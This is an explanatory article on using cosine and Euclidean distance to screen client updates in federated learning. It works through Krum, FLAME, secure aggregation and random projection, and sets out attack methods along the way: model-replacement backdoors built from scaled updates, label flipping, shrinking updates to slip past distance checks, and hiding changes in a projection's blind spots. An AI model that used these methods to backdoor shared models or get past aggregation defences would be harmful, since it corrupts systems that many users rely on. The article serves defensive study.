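# Cosine and Euclidean distance for comparing model updates in federated learning

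## Model updates, malicious clients and the averaging step

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the phones, hospitals, banks or other clients that hold it. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the shared model, and a central server merges the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, since the photos and typed messages on them are useful for training and often too private to collect. The method has since spread to consumer products such as Google's Gboard keyboard. According to Avent, Kairouz and colleagues in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a system that trains across phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices in each round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, while one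 that trains across organisations has 2 to 100 clients.

The server has to combine model updates whose origin it cannot check, and some may come from faulty or malicious clients. Many defences therefore begin by measuring the distances between updates. Two common measures are Euclidean distance, which depends on the updates' lengths and the angle between them, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle.

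### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks n clients and sends each the current global model G. Client i trains G on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The client takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest), moves the model's parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats with the next batch. It then returns the trained model, W_i. The server averages the n returned models to get G for the next round.

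Defences mostly work with the update u_i = W_i − G, the change that client i made. Every client started from the same G, so averaging the models and averaging the updates come to the same thing:

G_new = (1/n) Σ W_i = G + (1/n) Σ u_i

McMahan and colleagues' original algorithm gives more weight to clients with more data. Researchers studying attacks often weight clients equally instead, because a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, *BackFed*, 2025).

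The shared starting point matters for both averaging and comparing updates. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images and then averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network. A shared start also makes two updates comparable, because both are displacements from the same G.

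### From a network to a vector

A neural network consists of tables of numbers, at least one for each layer. To compare two updates as wholes, the server flattens each one by writing out its tables one after another, in a fixed order, as a single list. The smaller of McMahan and colleagues' two digit-recognition networks has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 200 units and 10 outputs. The first layer needs 784 × 200 weights and 200 offsets, or 157,000 numbers; the second needs 40,200 and the third 2,010. The flattened update therefore has 199,210 coordinates, each giving the change in one number. An update to the larger network has 1,663,370. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) also joins the vectors for the separate layers into one vector, with as many entries as the model has parameters.

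Roughly, an update's direction determines which behaviour changes and its length determines by how much. If a client takes one step of gradient descent on all its data with step size η, its update is exactly −η times the gradient, so the update points towards lower error on that client's data. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) contains this result for fine-tuned models, where the difference between the trained and original weights is called a task vector. With more training, this equality is only approximate, with an error of order η² according to *Model Merging* (2026). That paper also reports that, on several vision benchmarks, the gradient of the first pass over the data dominates both the size and the direction of the whole trajectory.

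Model editing also gives more concrete evidence that the direction of an update affects a model's behaviour. Adding a task vector to a model teaches it the task, and subtracting the vector makes it forget the task. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) builds on this pattern to strengthen chosen traits in language models.

An update's length is a less reliable guide than its direction. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) expands updates in powers of the learning rate η and shows that halving an update is not quite the same as training at half the learning rate. Both halve the accumulated gradient, but there is also a correction because each training step starts where the previous one ended. Halving the update halves this correction, while halving the learning rate quarters it. A large enough multiple of a good update can also move the model well past the region where the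 gradient helps predict the error.

### One client among ten

Suppose an update has only two coordinates, and nine honest clients each send (1, 0). If the tenth client is honest too, the average is (1, 0). If it sends (−9, 50) instead, the ten updates sum to (0, 50) and the average is (0, 5). This cancels the honest contribution and moves the model in a direction that no other client proposed. The tenth client can produce any average by sending ten times that average minus the sum of the other nine updates. To get (0, 500), for example, it sends (−9, 5000).

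Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved the general result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that if the server combines the vectors in any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single client can make the result equal any vector. Reweighting the average therefore doesn't help unless the server knows which client's weight to set to zero. The proof assumes the attacker can see the other updates, but an attacker can get close to its target without seeing them. In the example, a client that sends (0, 5000) gets an average of (0.9, 500), which differs from its target only by the honest clients' small contribution.

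This is possible because the malicious updates are much longer, with lengths of 50 and 5,000 compared with 1 for the honest updates. To limit the effect of length, many servers clip long updates before averaging.

### What attackers want and what they can alter

A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, whether through malice or a fault such as a hardware error. The term comes from distributed computing and describes the worst case rather than a specific attack strategy.

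Some attackers want to ruin the model, so that its accuracy falls on all inputs or training never converges. Others want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses and work normally on the rest. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker picked. A backdoor is harder to notice because the attacker wants accuracy on ordinary inputs to stay high. The two aims can overlap. Avent and colleagues point out that a backdoor triggered by a feature present in every test example would ruin the whole model.

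Malicious clients also differ in what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls only the data can poison it, and the client then trains on it as normal. In label flipping, for instance, the attacker relabels every 0 in a dataset with classes 0 to 9 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. An attacker who controls the client's software can write the update directly. Poisoned data affect the shared model only through the client's update, so a defence that withstood every possible update would also withstand poisoned data. A defence that withstood poisoned data might not withstand updates written directly. Writing the update directly appears to be far more effective. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers who altered their updates by model replacement reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 participants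 to do the same.

### What the server sees

The server holds G and the returned models, so it can compute every update, but it doesn't see the data or the training run. An update is a vector of 199,210 numbers, and nothing in it proves that a client computed it from real examples. The server often lacks a trusted, representative dataset, so it can't easily test the returned models itself. Dao and colleagues exclude such a dataset from their benchmark because, they argue, requiring one contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning.

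Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates and lets the server recover only their sum. The server therefore cannot tell which client's update is far from the others, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that this made anomaly detection impossible. Researchers have since built schemes that compute distances on encrypted or secret-shared updates, but Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues note in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) that the comparisons remain resource-intensive. In their own system, the server receives the clients' weights unencrypted, which allows it to inspect updates but reduces privacy somewhat. Most defences that measure distances assume the same access.

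Every client receives G, including malicious ones, which may share what they have with each other. Papers differ on what else the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues assume full knowledge of the server's rule and of every honest update, while Dao and colleagues assume neither. A defence that works against an attacker without this knowledge may fail against one who has it.

### Why most clients must be honest

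The server has no data to test updates against, so it can only compare them with one another. Treating the typical updates as honest requires an assumption, usually that honest clients outnumber malicious ones. If f of the n clients are malicious, this means n > 2f, which *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) assumes. If malicious clients were the majority and sent similar updates, a rule that selects the updates closest to most others would select theirs.

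The honest majority has to hold among the clients in each round. Suppose 30% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random. By the binomial formula, five or more of the ten are malicious in about 15% of rounds. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) avoided this problem in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* by having every client take part in every round, which is practical for a few dozen organisations but not for a million phones. A robust rule needs an honest majority to work, but having one does not guarantee safety, as the case of 8 attackers among 80,000 participants shows.

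### Why honest updates differ

Honest clients never send identical updates. If they did, as in the example with ten clients, finding the attacker would be trivial. How much their updates differ depends on whether the data are independent and identically distributed (IID).

With IID data, every client's examples come from the same distribution, so the clients' gradients agree on average and differ only because of random sampling. Blanchard and colleagues depict them as arrows scattered around the true gradient. Making the batch four times as large halves the typical deviation. Under these conditions, a distant update is suspicious.

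With non-IID data, the clients' distributions differ, so honest updates point in different directions whatever the batch size. Avent and colleagues list several ways the distributions can differ. Clients may hold different labels, since kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia or zoos. They may write the same letters with a different slant. The same label may cover different things, as when parked cars are covered in snow in one region but never in another. People may also attach different labels to the same input, for example when judging the sentiment of a sentence.

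Clients also hold different amounts of data, which affects the length of their updates. In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, a client that makes five passes over its data in batches of ten takes 25 steps if it has 50 examples and 250 steps if it has 500. The client with more data will tend to return a longer update even if both clients are honest.

Non-IID data are the normal case in federated learning, and defences struggle with them. Li and colleagues tested eight robust aggregation rules, which merge updates in ways meant to limit the effect of malicious ones, under five attacks. All eight did markedly worse on non-IID data, and some failed even without an attacker. If only one client has examples of kangaroos, a rule that discards updates far from the rest will discard that client's update, and the model will have less chance to learn what a kangaroo is.

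### Where distances enter

The server can use distances in three main ways. First, it can discard outliers before averaging. Lesaignoux and colleagues score each client by the cosine similarity between its weights and the sum of all clients' weights, and drop clients that score below a threshold. Krum, a more drastic rule from Blanchard and colleagues, adds up each update's squared Euclidean distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Second, the server can group clients with similar updates and trust the larger group, on the assumption that most clients are honest. Third, it can keep every client but give distant updates less weight, which does less harm than discarding them when the distant client is honest.

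All of these depend on how distance is measured, and the two usual measures can rank the same updates in opposite orders. If an honest update is (1, 0), then (10, 0) points the same way but is ten times as long, and (−1, 0) has the same length but points the opposite way. The Euclidean distance from the honest update is 9 for (10, 0) and only 2 for (−1, 0), while the cosine distance is 0 for (10, 0) and 2, the maximum, for (−1, 0). A server would therefore find (10, 0) more suspicious by Euclidean distance and (−1, 0) more suspicious by cosine distance.

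## The two distance formulas and how they are related

The squared Euclidean distance between two updates is the sum of a term for their difference in length and a term proportional to their cosine distance. Even so, Euclidean and cosine distance can rank the same updates in opposite orders.

### The formulas

Let u_i and u_j be two updates with d coordinates each, and let u_i[k] be the k-th coordinate of u_i. Their Euclidean distance is

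e_ij = ||u_i − u_j|| = √( Σ_k (u_i[k] − u_j[k])² )

To compute the Euclidean distance between two updates, the server subtracts one from the other coordinate by coordinate, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. In two dimensions this is Pythagoras' theorem. The distance is 0 for identical updates and has no fixed upper limit, but for any two updates it lies between the difference and the sum of their lengths.

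Cosine distance uses the inner product, u_i · u_j = Σ_k u_i[k] u_j[k], and divides it by both lengths:

c_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (||u_i|| ||u_j||) = 1 − Σ_k u_i[k] u_j[k] / ( √(Σ_k u_i[k]²) √(Σ_k u_j[k]²) )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle θ between the updates, which many papers report directly as "cosine similarity". It lies between −1 and 1, so cosine distance lies between 0 and 2. The distance is 0 when the updates point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

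With many coordinates, a cosine distance close to 1 is also what we would expect by chance. The cosine of the angle between two independent random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for d coordinates, or about 0.002 for the network with 199,210 parameters. For this network, a cosine distance of 0.9 is about 45 standard deviations below the value expected by chance, even though the corresponding angle of 84° looks like almost no agreement in a two-dimensional drawing.

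*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a defence against backdoors, uses both formulas to compare the returned models W_i instead of the updates. *FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) implements the same defence on a programmable chip and computes cosine distance on the models' differences from G. Subtracting G does not change the Euclidean distance between two models but can change their cosine distance a great deal.

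### A length term and an angle term

For two updates u and v, multiplying out the squared differences gives

||u − v||² = ||u||² + ||v||² − 2 u · v

The inner product u · v equals ||u|| ||v|| cos θ. Substituting this, then subtracting and adding 2||u|| ||v||, gives

||u − v||² = (||u|| − ||v||)² + 2||u|| ||v|| (1 − cos θ)

The squared Euclidean distance between updates u and v is the sum of two terms. The first, (||u|| − ||v||)², depends only on the lengths and is zero when they are equal. The second is the cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of the lengths, so the same angle adds more distance between long updates than between short ones. Two updates at right angles are 1.41 apart if each has length 1, and 14.1 apart if each has length 10. If one update is much shorter than the other, the angle has little effect on the Euclidean distance. When the lengths are 1 and 0.01, the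 distance is between 0.99 and 1.01 whatever the angle.

The Euclidean distance e_ij depends on the angle between two updates as well as the difference in their magnitudes. The updates (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, have the same magnitude, so the whole distance between them comes from the angle term. It is therefore only partly right to describe e_ij as a measure of the difference in magnitude, as Nguyen and colleagues do, and as Ferenczi, Samanta and colleagues (2026) do in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers*.

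If u and v both have length 1, the length term vanishes and the identity becomes

||u − v||² = 2(1 − cos θ)

For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs of updates in the same order. The rankings also agree when all updates share some other length. A server that normalises every update before measuring Euclidean distance is comparing only the angles between updates.

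Cosine and Euclidean distance rank pairs of unit-length updates in the same order, but sums of these distances can rank updates differently. Krum adds up squared Euclidean distances, which on unit vectors are twice the cosine distances, so it picks the same update with either measure. A rule that adds up unsquared Euclidean distances may pick a different one. Suppose one unit-length update has cosine distances of 0 and 0.5 from its two neighbours, and another has 0.245 from both of its neighbours. The cosine distances sum to 0.5 for the first update and 0.49 for the second, so the second has the smaller sum. The Euclidean distances are 0 and 1 for the first and 0.7 and 0.7 for the second, so they sum to 1 and 1.4, and the first has the smaller sum.

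### A worked example

The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) both have length 5, and their inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the cosine distance is 0.04 and the angle is about 16°. The coordinates differ by −1 and 1, so the Euclidean distance is √2, or about 1.41. The identity gives the same distance, since its length term is 0 and its angle term is 2 × 5 × 5 × 0.04 = 2, the square of √2.

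Replacing v by 10v = (40, 30) raises the inner product to 240 and the length of the second vector to 50, so the cosine is 240/250 = 0.96 and the cosine distance is still 0.04. The coordinates now differ by −37 and −26, so the Euclidean distance is √2045, or about 45.2. In the identity, the length term is (5 − 50)² = 2025 and the angle term is 2 × 5 × 50 × 0.04 = 20, which add up to 2045. The length term makes up 99% of the squared distance, although the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

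### What changes each distance

The same pair of vectors shows how each distance responds to other changes:

| Change | Resulting pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| Multiply v by 10 | (3, 4) and (40, 30) | 45.2 | 0.04 |
| Multiply both by 10 | (30, 40) and (40, 30) | 14.1 | 0.04 |
| Multiply v by −1 | (3, 4) and (−4, −3) | 9.90 | 1.96 |
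| Add (−3, −3) to both | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Add (100, 100) to both | (103, 104) and (104, 103) | 1.41 | 0.00005 |

Multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves cosine distance unchanged, because the factor appears in both the inner product and the vector's length and cancels. Multiplying by a negative number also reverses the vector's direction, which changes the sign of the cosine and turns a cosine distance of c into 2 − c. Ferenczi and colleagues test an attack of this kind, in which malicious clients send −μ, where μ is the mean of the honest updates.

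Adding the same vector to both updates leaves Euclidean distance unchanged, because the added vector cancels in the subtraction, but it can change cosine distance to almost any value, as the last two rows of the table show. Whether a server compares models or updates therefore affects only cosine distance. A model is W_i = G + u_i, so going from updates to models adds G to every vector. If G is long compared with the updates, all the cosine distances shrink towards zero.

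The order in which the server flattens the network's tables doesn't affect either distance, as long as it uses the same order for every client. More generally, applying the same rotation to every update leaves both distances unchanged.

### Updates of length zero

A client that returns G unchanged sends an update of zeros. Its Euclidean distance from any other update is that update's length. Its cosine distance is undefined, because a zero vector has no direction and the formula divides by zero.

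Ferenczi and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by adding 10⁻⁸ to the product of the lengths. A zero update then has cosine distance 1 from every other update, as if it were at right angles to all of them. The constant also distorts the distance between very short updates. For two identical updates of length 0.0001, the inner product is 10⁻⁸ and the denominator is 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the cosine distance is 0.5 instead of 0. A server could instead set such short updates aside, since they barely affect an average.

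### The triangle inequality

Euclidean distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. So if two updates are each within distance r of a reference, they are at most 2r apart.

Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two vectors can't exceed the total distance through a third. The vector (1, 1) points halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), at a cosine distance of 0.293 from each. The two steps add up to 0.586, but the direct cosine distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1. A metric, the mathematical term for a proper distance, must also give different vectors a nonzero distance, but the cosine distance between (1, 0) and (10, 0) is 0.

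Unlike cosine distance, the angle between vectors obeys the triangle inequality. In the example, the two 45° steps add up to the direct angle of 90°. A server can convert cosine distance c to an angle with θ = arccos(1 − c) without changing any ranking, because the angle grows whenever cosine distance grows. The Euclidean distance between the normalised vectors, √(2c), also obeys the inequality.

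Cosine distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which matters when a server accepts every update within some cosine distance c of a reference. Two accepted updates may be twice the permitted angle apart, so if the permitted angle is at most 90°, the cosine distance between them can reach 2c(2 − c). For small c, this is almost 4c. With c = 0.04, it is 0.157.

### What the comparison costs

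The server can get both distances from one table of inner products. Let g_ij = u_i · u_j. The diagonal entries g_ii are the squared lengths, so

e_ij² = g_ii + g_jj − 2g_ij and c_ij = 1 − g_ij / √(g_ii g_jj)

Each inner product takes d multiplications and about as many additions. Because the table is symmetric, the server needs to compute only n(n + 1)/2 inner products. This takes about n²d operations in total, or about two billion for 100 clients and 199,210 parameters. Either distance then takes only a few more operations per pair. However, when two long vectors are almost equal, the formula for e_ij² subtracts nearly equal numbers, and the rounding error can be larger than the result. Subtracting the vectors first is safer.

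The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of clients because the server compares every pair of updates. If it compares each update with a single reference, such as the average, the computation is proportional to nd, where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters in each update.

Li, Rieger and colleagues designed their chip around this calculation. One component subtracts G from each model and computes the lengths while another computes the inner products. The second component is a cascade of stages, each of which stores one update and compares it with those that follow. They say this reduces the time from order n² to order n. The chip still does the same number of multiplications but runs many of them in parallel, so the gain lasts only while it has room for enough stages. For 50 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, computing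 the cosine distances took 1.2 of the chip's 1.5 seconds of processing.

### Random projection to fewer dimensions

Another way to save work is to shorten the vectors before comparing them. In a random projection, the server multiplies every vector by the same random matrix, which turns d coordinates into a much smaller number m. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) fills the matrix with +1 and −1 at random, so each new coordinate is the sum of all the old ones with random signs. The server uses the short vectors only to decide which clients to accept, then averages those clients' full-length vectors.

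The method works because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections. For vectors u and v and their projections u′ and v′, it states that with high probability

(1 − ε)||u − v||² ≤ ||u′ − v′||² ≤ (1 + ε)||u − v||²

The required number of coordinates, m, depends on the permitted error ε and the chance of failure, but not on the original number, d. For ε = 0.1, Zhang and colleagues use 1,599 coordinates for ten clients and 3,240 for 128 clients. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, has 11 million parameters, so with 128 clients each vector is reduced to about 1/3,400 of its original number of coordinates.

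This guarantee applies to each pair separately. With Zhang and colleagues' settings and ten clients, their formula gives a failure probability of up to about 6% per pair, which is too high to guarantee that all 45 distances are accurate at once. The bound is pessimistic, though, since the typical error of a squared distance is about √(2/m), or 3.5% here. The bound also requires the server to divide the projected vectors by √m, a step missing from their projection formula. Omitting this step does not affect the comparison, because scaling all vectors by the same factor changes neither the ranking of Euclidean distances nor any cosine distance.

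For cosine distance, Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee:

(c − 2ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ c′ ≤ (c + 2ε)/(1 + ε)

Here the error 2ε is added to the distance instead of being proportional to it, so the bound is uninformative for updates that point in similar directions. In the example with c = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, c′ could be anything from 0 to 0.22, while the squared Euclidean distance of 2 stays between 1.8 and 2.2. The length-and-angle identity gives a better upper limit. Dividing u and v by their lengths makes their squared distance 2c. If projection preserves this distance and both lengths to within ε, applying the identity to the projected vectors shows that c′ is at most c(1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or 0.049 in the example. Projection therefore preserves small cosine distances better than the published bound suggests.

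The lemma also assumes that clients choose their updates without knowing the random matrix. Because m is much smaller than d, many long vectors project to zero. A malicious client that knew the matrix could add one of these vectors to its update and change the model without affecting either projected distance. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the servers agree on the random seed between themselves.

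Ferenczi and colleagues instead shorten updates by keeping only the 1,000 coordinates that vary most across clients. This method has no comparable guarantee. Dropping coordinates never increases Euclidean distance, but it can raise or lower cosine distance. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine distance of about 0.01. Their third coordinates are equal, so this method would drop that coordinate first, which would raise the cosine distance to 1.

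### Computing distances on encrypted updates

Secret sharing is one way to compute distances on hidden updates. Each client splits every number into two random-looking parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of two servers. The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, because each server just adds its own parts, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers. Multiplication is also harder than addition in the widely used Paillier scheme for homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A server can add two encrypted numbers or multiply one by a known number, but it can't multiply two encrypted numbers on its own.

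The server can rank updates by squared Euclidean distance, which gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance and needs only subtraction, multiplication and addition. Cosine distance also needs two square roots and a division, which are awkward to compute on hidden numbers. *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (2024) illustrates the effort in a different application, running a language model on private inputs. Its two parties convert their shares to another number system and then run a separate protocol just to compute one over a square root.

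System designers avoid these operations in several ways:

- **Unit-length updates.** Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, have clients normalise their updates before encrypting them, and the servers check that each length is 1. The cosine is then just an inner product, and the check needs only a sum of squares.
- **A separate encrypted length.** *PRoVeFL* (2026) handles the length as an encrypted value of its own in the cosine formula, whereas its Euclidean formula uses only squared differences.
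- **Revealing the results.** Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, let one of two servers learn each update's length and its cosine similarity to a trusted update, but nothing else about it. Division and square roots are easy once a server can see the numbers involved.
- **Testing a threshold.** To check whether the cosine is at least some positive number s, a server can test whether u · v is positive and (u · v)² is at least s²||u||²||v||². This needs no division or square root, though comparing hidden numbers has its own cost.

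Letting clients report the lengths of their own updates saves computation, but Qin and colleagues point out that a malicious client can falsify the length. If its update has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the reference, it can report half the true length and the server will calculate a similarity of 1.

Hiding updates with a shared mask is also risky. Adding the same random vector to every update preserves the differences between them, so distances can still be computed, but it also reveals those differences. Wu and colleagues found this weakness in ShieldFL, an encrypted defence based on cosine similarity that applies the same noise to every client's gradient and to the reference. Anyone who sees the masked vectors and knows one client's gradient can work out all the others.

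For large models, however, the square roots and divisions are a small part of the total work, because they occur once per client or pair, while the inner products need a multiplication for every parameter. Zhang and colleagues ran secret-shared versions of FLAME, which uses cosine distance, and of Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates and uses Euclidean distance. With ResNet-18 and 32 clients, FLAME took 14,840 seconds per round and Multi-Krum took 14,845. The two rules differ in more than their distance measure, but the similar times suggest that cosine distance adds little running time at this size.

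Cosine distance appears to need more computation than Euclidean distance mainly because it requires the length of each update. Comparing n updates by Euclidean distance takes n(n − 1)/2 sums of squares. Cosine distance takes the same number of inner products, plus the squared length of each update. It should therefore need (n + 1)/(n − 1) times as many multiplications, or 1.67 times as many for four clients and 1.06 for 32. The amounts of data exchanged in the preparatory phase closely match these ratios. With ResNet-18, FLAME needed 323 gigabytes for four clients and 17,039 for 32, while Multi-Krum needed 194 and 15,974.

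Both measures are slow to compute securely because they require multiplying hidden numbers. According to Li, Rieger and colleagues, secure computation raises FLAME's running time for 50 CIFAR-10 models from 2.6 to 766 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues measured about six hours per round for 100 clients and a word-prediction model with 20 million parameters. They consider this acceptable because phones are often offline and the server has to wait for them anyway. But at that speed, 500 rounds, the low end of the range for phone-based systems, would take more than four months.

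Random projection helps much more here than it does with unencrypted updates. The projection matrix isn't hidden and its entries are all +1 or −1, so the servers can project a hidden vector using only additions and subtractions. Zhang and colleagues' version cut FLAME's time for ResNet-18 and 32 clients from 14,840 seconds to about 133, and they report nearly the same resistance to attacks. Qin and colleagues project updates before comparing them with the trusted update, which made their system 25 to 35 times faster. They report that the defence still worked with 10,000 times fewer coordinates.

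In the design by Li, Rieger and colleagues, clients send encrypted models to a protected area of the chip, which decrypts them and computes the distances where the server operator cannot see them. Running FLAME on 50 CIFAR-10 models this way took 1.5 seconds, about 500 times faster than with secure computation. But clients have to trust the hardware, and the design does not cover physical attacks on it.

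## How rescaling an update defeats raw Euclidean distance

A malicious client can multiply its update by any positive number γ before sending it. This changes the update's Euclidean distances to the other updates but not its cosine distances. A large γ gives the update more influence on an average, and a small γ can bring it closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. If the server judges distances relative to the spread of all updates, one extremely long update can also increase that spread enough for less obvious attacks to pass. Krum, the best-known rule based on Euclidean distance, usually withstands a single enlarged update but can fail against shrunken ones.

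### How Krum chooses an update

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, is designed to tolerate up to f malicious clients, where f is set in advance and n must be greater than 2f + 2. The server scores each update by summing the squared distances from it to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then applies only the lowest-scoring update to G.

Suppose five clients send the one-coordinate updates 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 10, and f = 1. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while 10 has a score of 8.6² + 8.8², or about 151. Krum therefore selects 1.1 and moves the model by that amount, whereas plain averaging would move it by 2.94.

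Krum ignores distant updates because two malicious clients could otherwise work together to get one of their updates chosen. Suppose five honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, one malicious client sends 100, and another sends 17.67, which is the average of all seven updates. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of points, so a rule that counted every distance would choose 17.67. Krum with f = 2 counts only the three nearest neighbours, which gives 17.67 a score of about 804, compared with 0.06 for the honest update 1.2.

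Malicious clients can still help one another by sending identical updates. Each copy then has up to f − 1 neighbours at distance zero. But its score covers n − f − 2 neighbours, so at least n − 2f − 1 of them must be honest. The condition n > 2f + 2 makes this at least two, so a malicious update can't be selected unless it is reasonably close to some honest ones.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that, with IID data, Krum's average choice lies within 90° of the true gradient if the honest updates stay close to it. For ten clients and one attacker, their formula requires the honest updates' typical deviation from the gradient to be less than 21% of the gradient's length. For 25 clients and 11 attackers, the limit is 1.7%. Even the looser limit requires honest updates to agree closely, with a cosine of about 0.96 or more between two of them.

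*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a slight variant of Krum that applies however widely the honest updates scatter. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest mean is at most κ times the honest updates' average squared distance from that mean, where

κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f))

For ten clients and one attacker, κ is 6.75. The bound limits the distance from the honest mean but not the direction, so if honest updates scatter widely, an update that points the opposite way can easily satisfy it.

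### Enlarging an update to replace the model

Under plain averaging, a malicious client can use a large γ to replace the global model with one of its own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants. The average update then has to be X − G, and the attacker can force it in the same way as the tenth client in the earlier example, by sending

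u_m = n(X − G) − Σ u_i

where the sum runs over the honest updates.

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates, but they partly cancel when the model is close to convergence, so it can leave their sum out of its calculation. It trains a backdoored model X, subtracts the current global model G, multiplies the difference by γ = n, and sends n(X − G). The server divides by n when it averages, so the new global model is approximately X.

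The approximation is good even if the honest updates don't cancel completely. If nine honest updates have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length 3. The average then differs from X by 0.3, which is 30% of the length of a single honest update.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' setup, the server divides by the total number of participants n and multiplies by a learning rate η, so the scaling factor γ needed to fully replace the model is n/η. This was 100 in both their image and word-prediction experiments. A single attacker in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas poisoned data alone failed to introduce the backdoor. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can increase γ from round to round and watch how well the backdoor works. Even when γ is too small to fully replace the model, the backdoor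 can still be effective.

### Why Krum normally rejects a lone enlarged update

Krum normally rejects a lone enlarged update because it is far from the others. Suppose nine honest updates have length 1 and the attacker sends one of length 10. By the triangle inequality, the malicious update is at least 9 from every honest one, whatever its direction, and honest updates are at most 2 apart. With f = 1, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours, so the malicious update scores at least 7 × 81 = 567 and an honest one at most 7 × 4 = 28.

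Several enlarged updates can do better if they lie close together. Suppose the honest updates are all a distance d apart and f malicious clients send identical updates at distance D from each of them. A malicious update then has n − 2f − 1 neighbours at distance D, and the rest are at distance zero. If D is greater than d, an honest update has n − f − 2 neighbours at distance d. Krum chooses a malicious update when

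(n − 2f − 1)D² < (n − f − 2)d²

D can be up to 1.29 times d with three attackers among ten clients, and up to 2.45 times d with 11 among 25. Identical copies therefore allow only limited enlargement, unless the round contains more malicious clients than Krum was set to tolerate.

Dao and colleagues found a case in which enlarged updates got past Krum. In their main image test, 100 clients hold non-IID parts of CIFAR-10, the server draws ten clients per round, and the attacker controls 10% of all clients. The ResNet-18 model has already converged when the attack begins. The attacker either enlarges its updates for model replacement in a single round, or trains on poisoned data whenever the server picks one of its clients over 300 rounds. The table shows the percentage of backdoored inputs on which the attack succeeded, averaged over 30 rounds. The handwriting data come from EMNIST, a set of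 handwritten letters and digits, or its federated version.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, averaging | CIFAR-10, Krum | Handwriting, averaging | Handwriting, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged updates, one round | 99.4 | 75.8 | 87.6 | 0.6 |
| Fixed trigger, many rounds | 58.2 | 5.1 | 65.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare inputs as trigger, many rounds | 46.6 | 32.5 | 91.6 | 96.5 |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL), many rounds | 96.9 | 31.9 | 60.1 | 3.4 |
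| Optimised trigger (IBA), many rounds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that Krum is reliable against attacks over many rounds but fails against the single-round attack. They attribute the failure to the enlarged updates being far from the honest ones but close to each other. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since Krum stopped the single-round attack almost completely on handwriting and failed against some many-round attacks.

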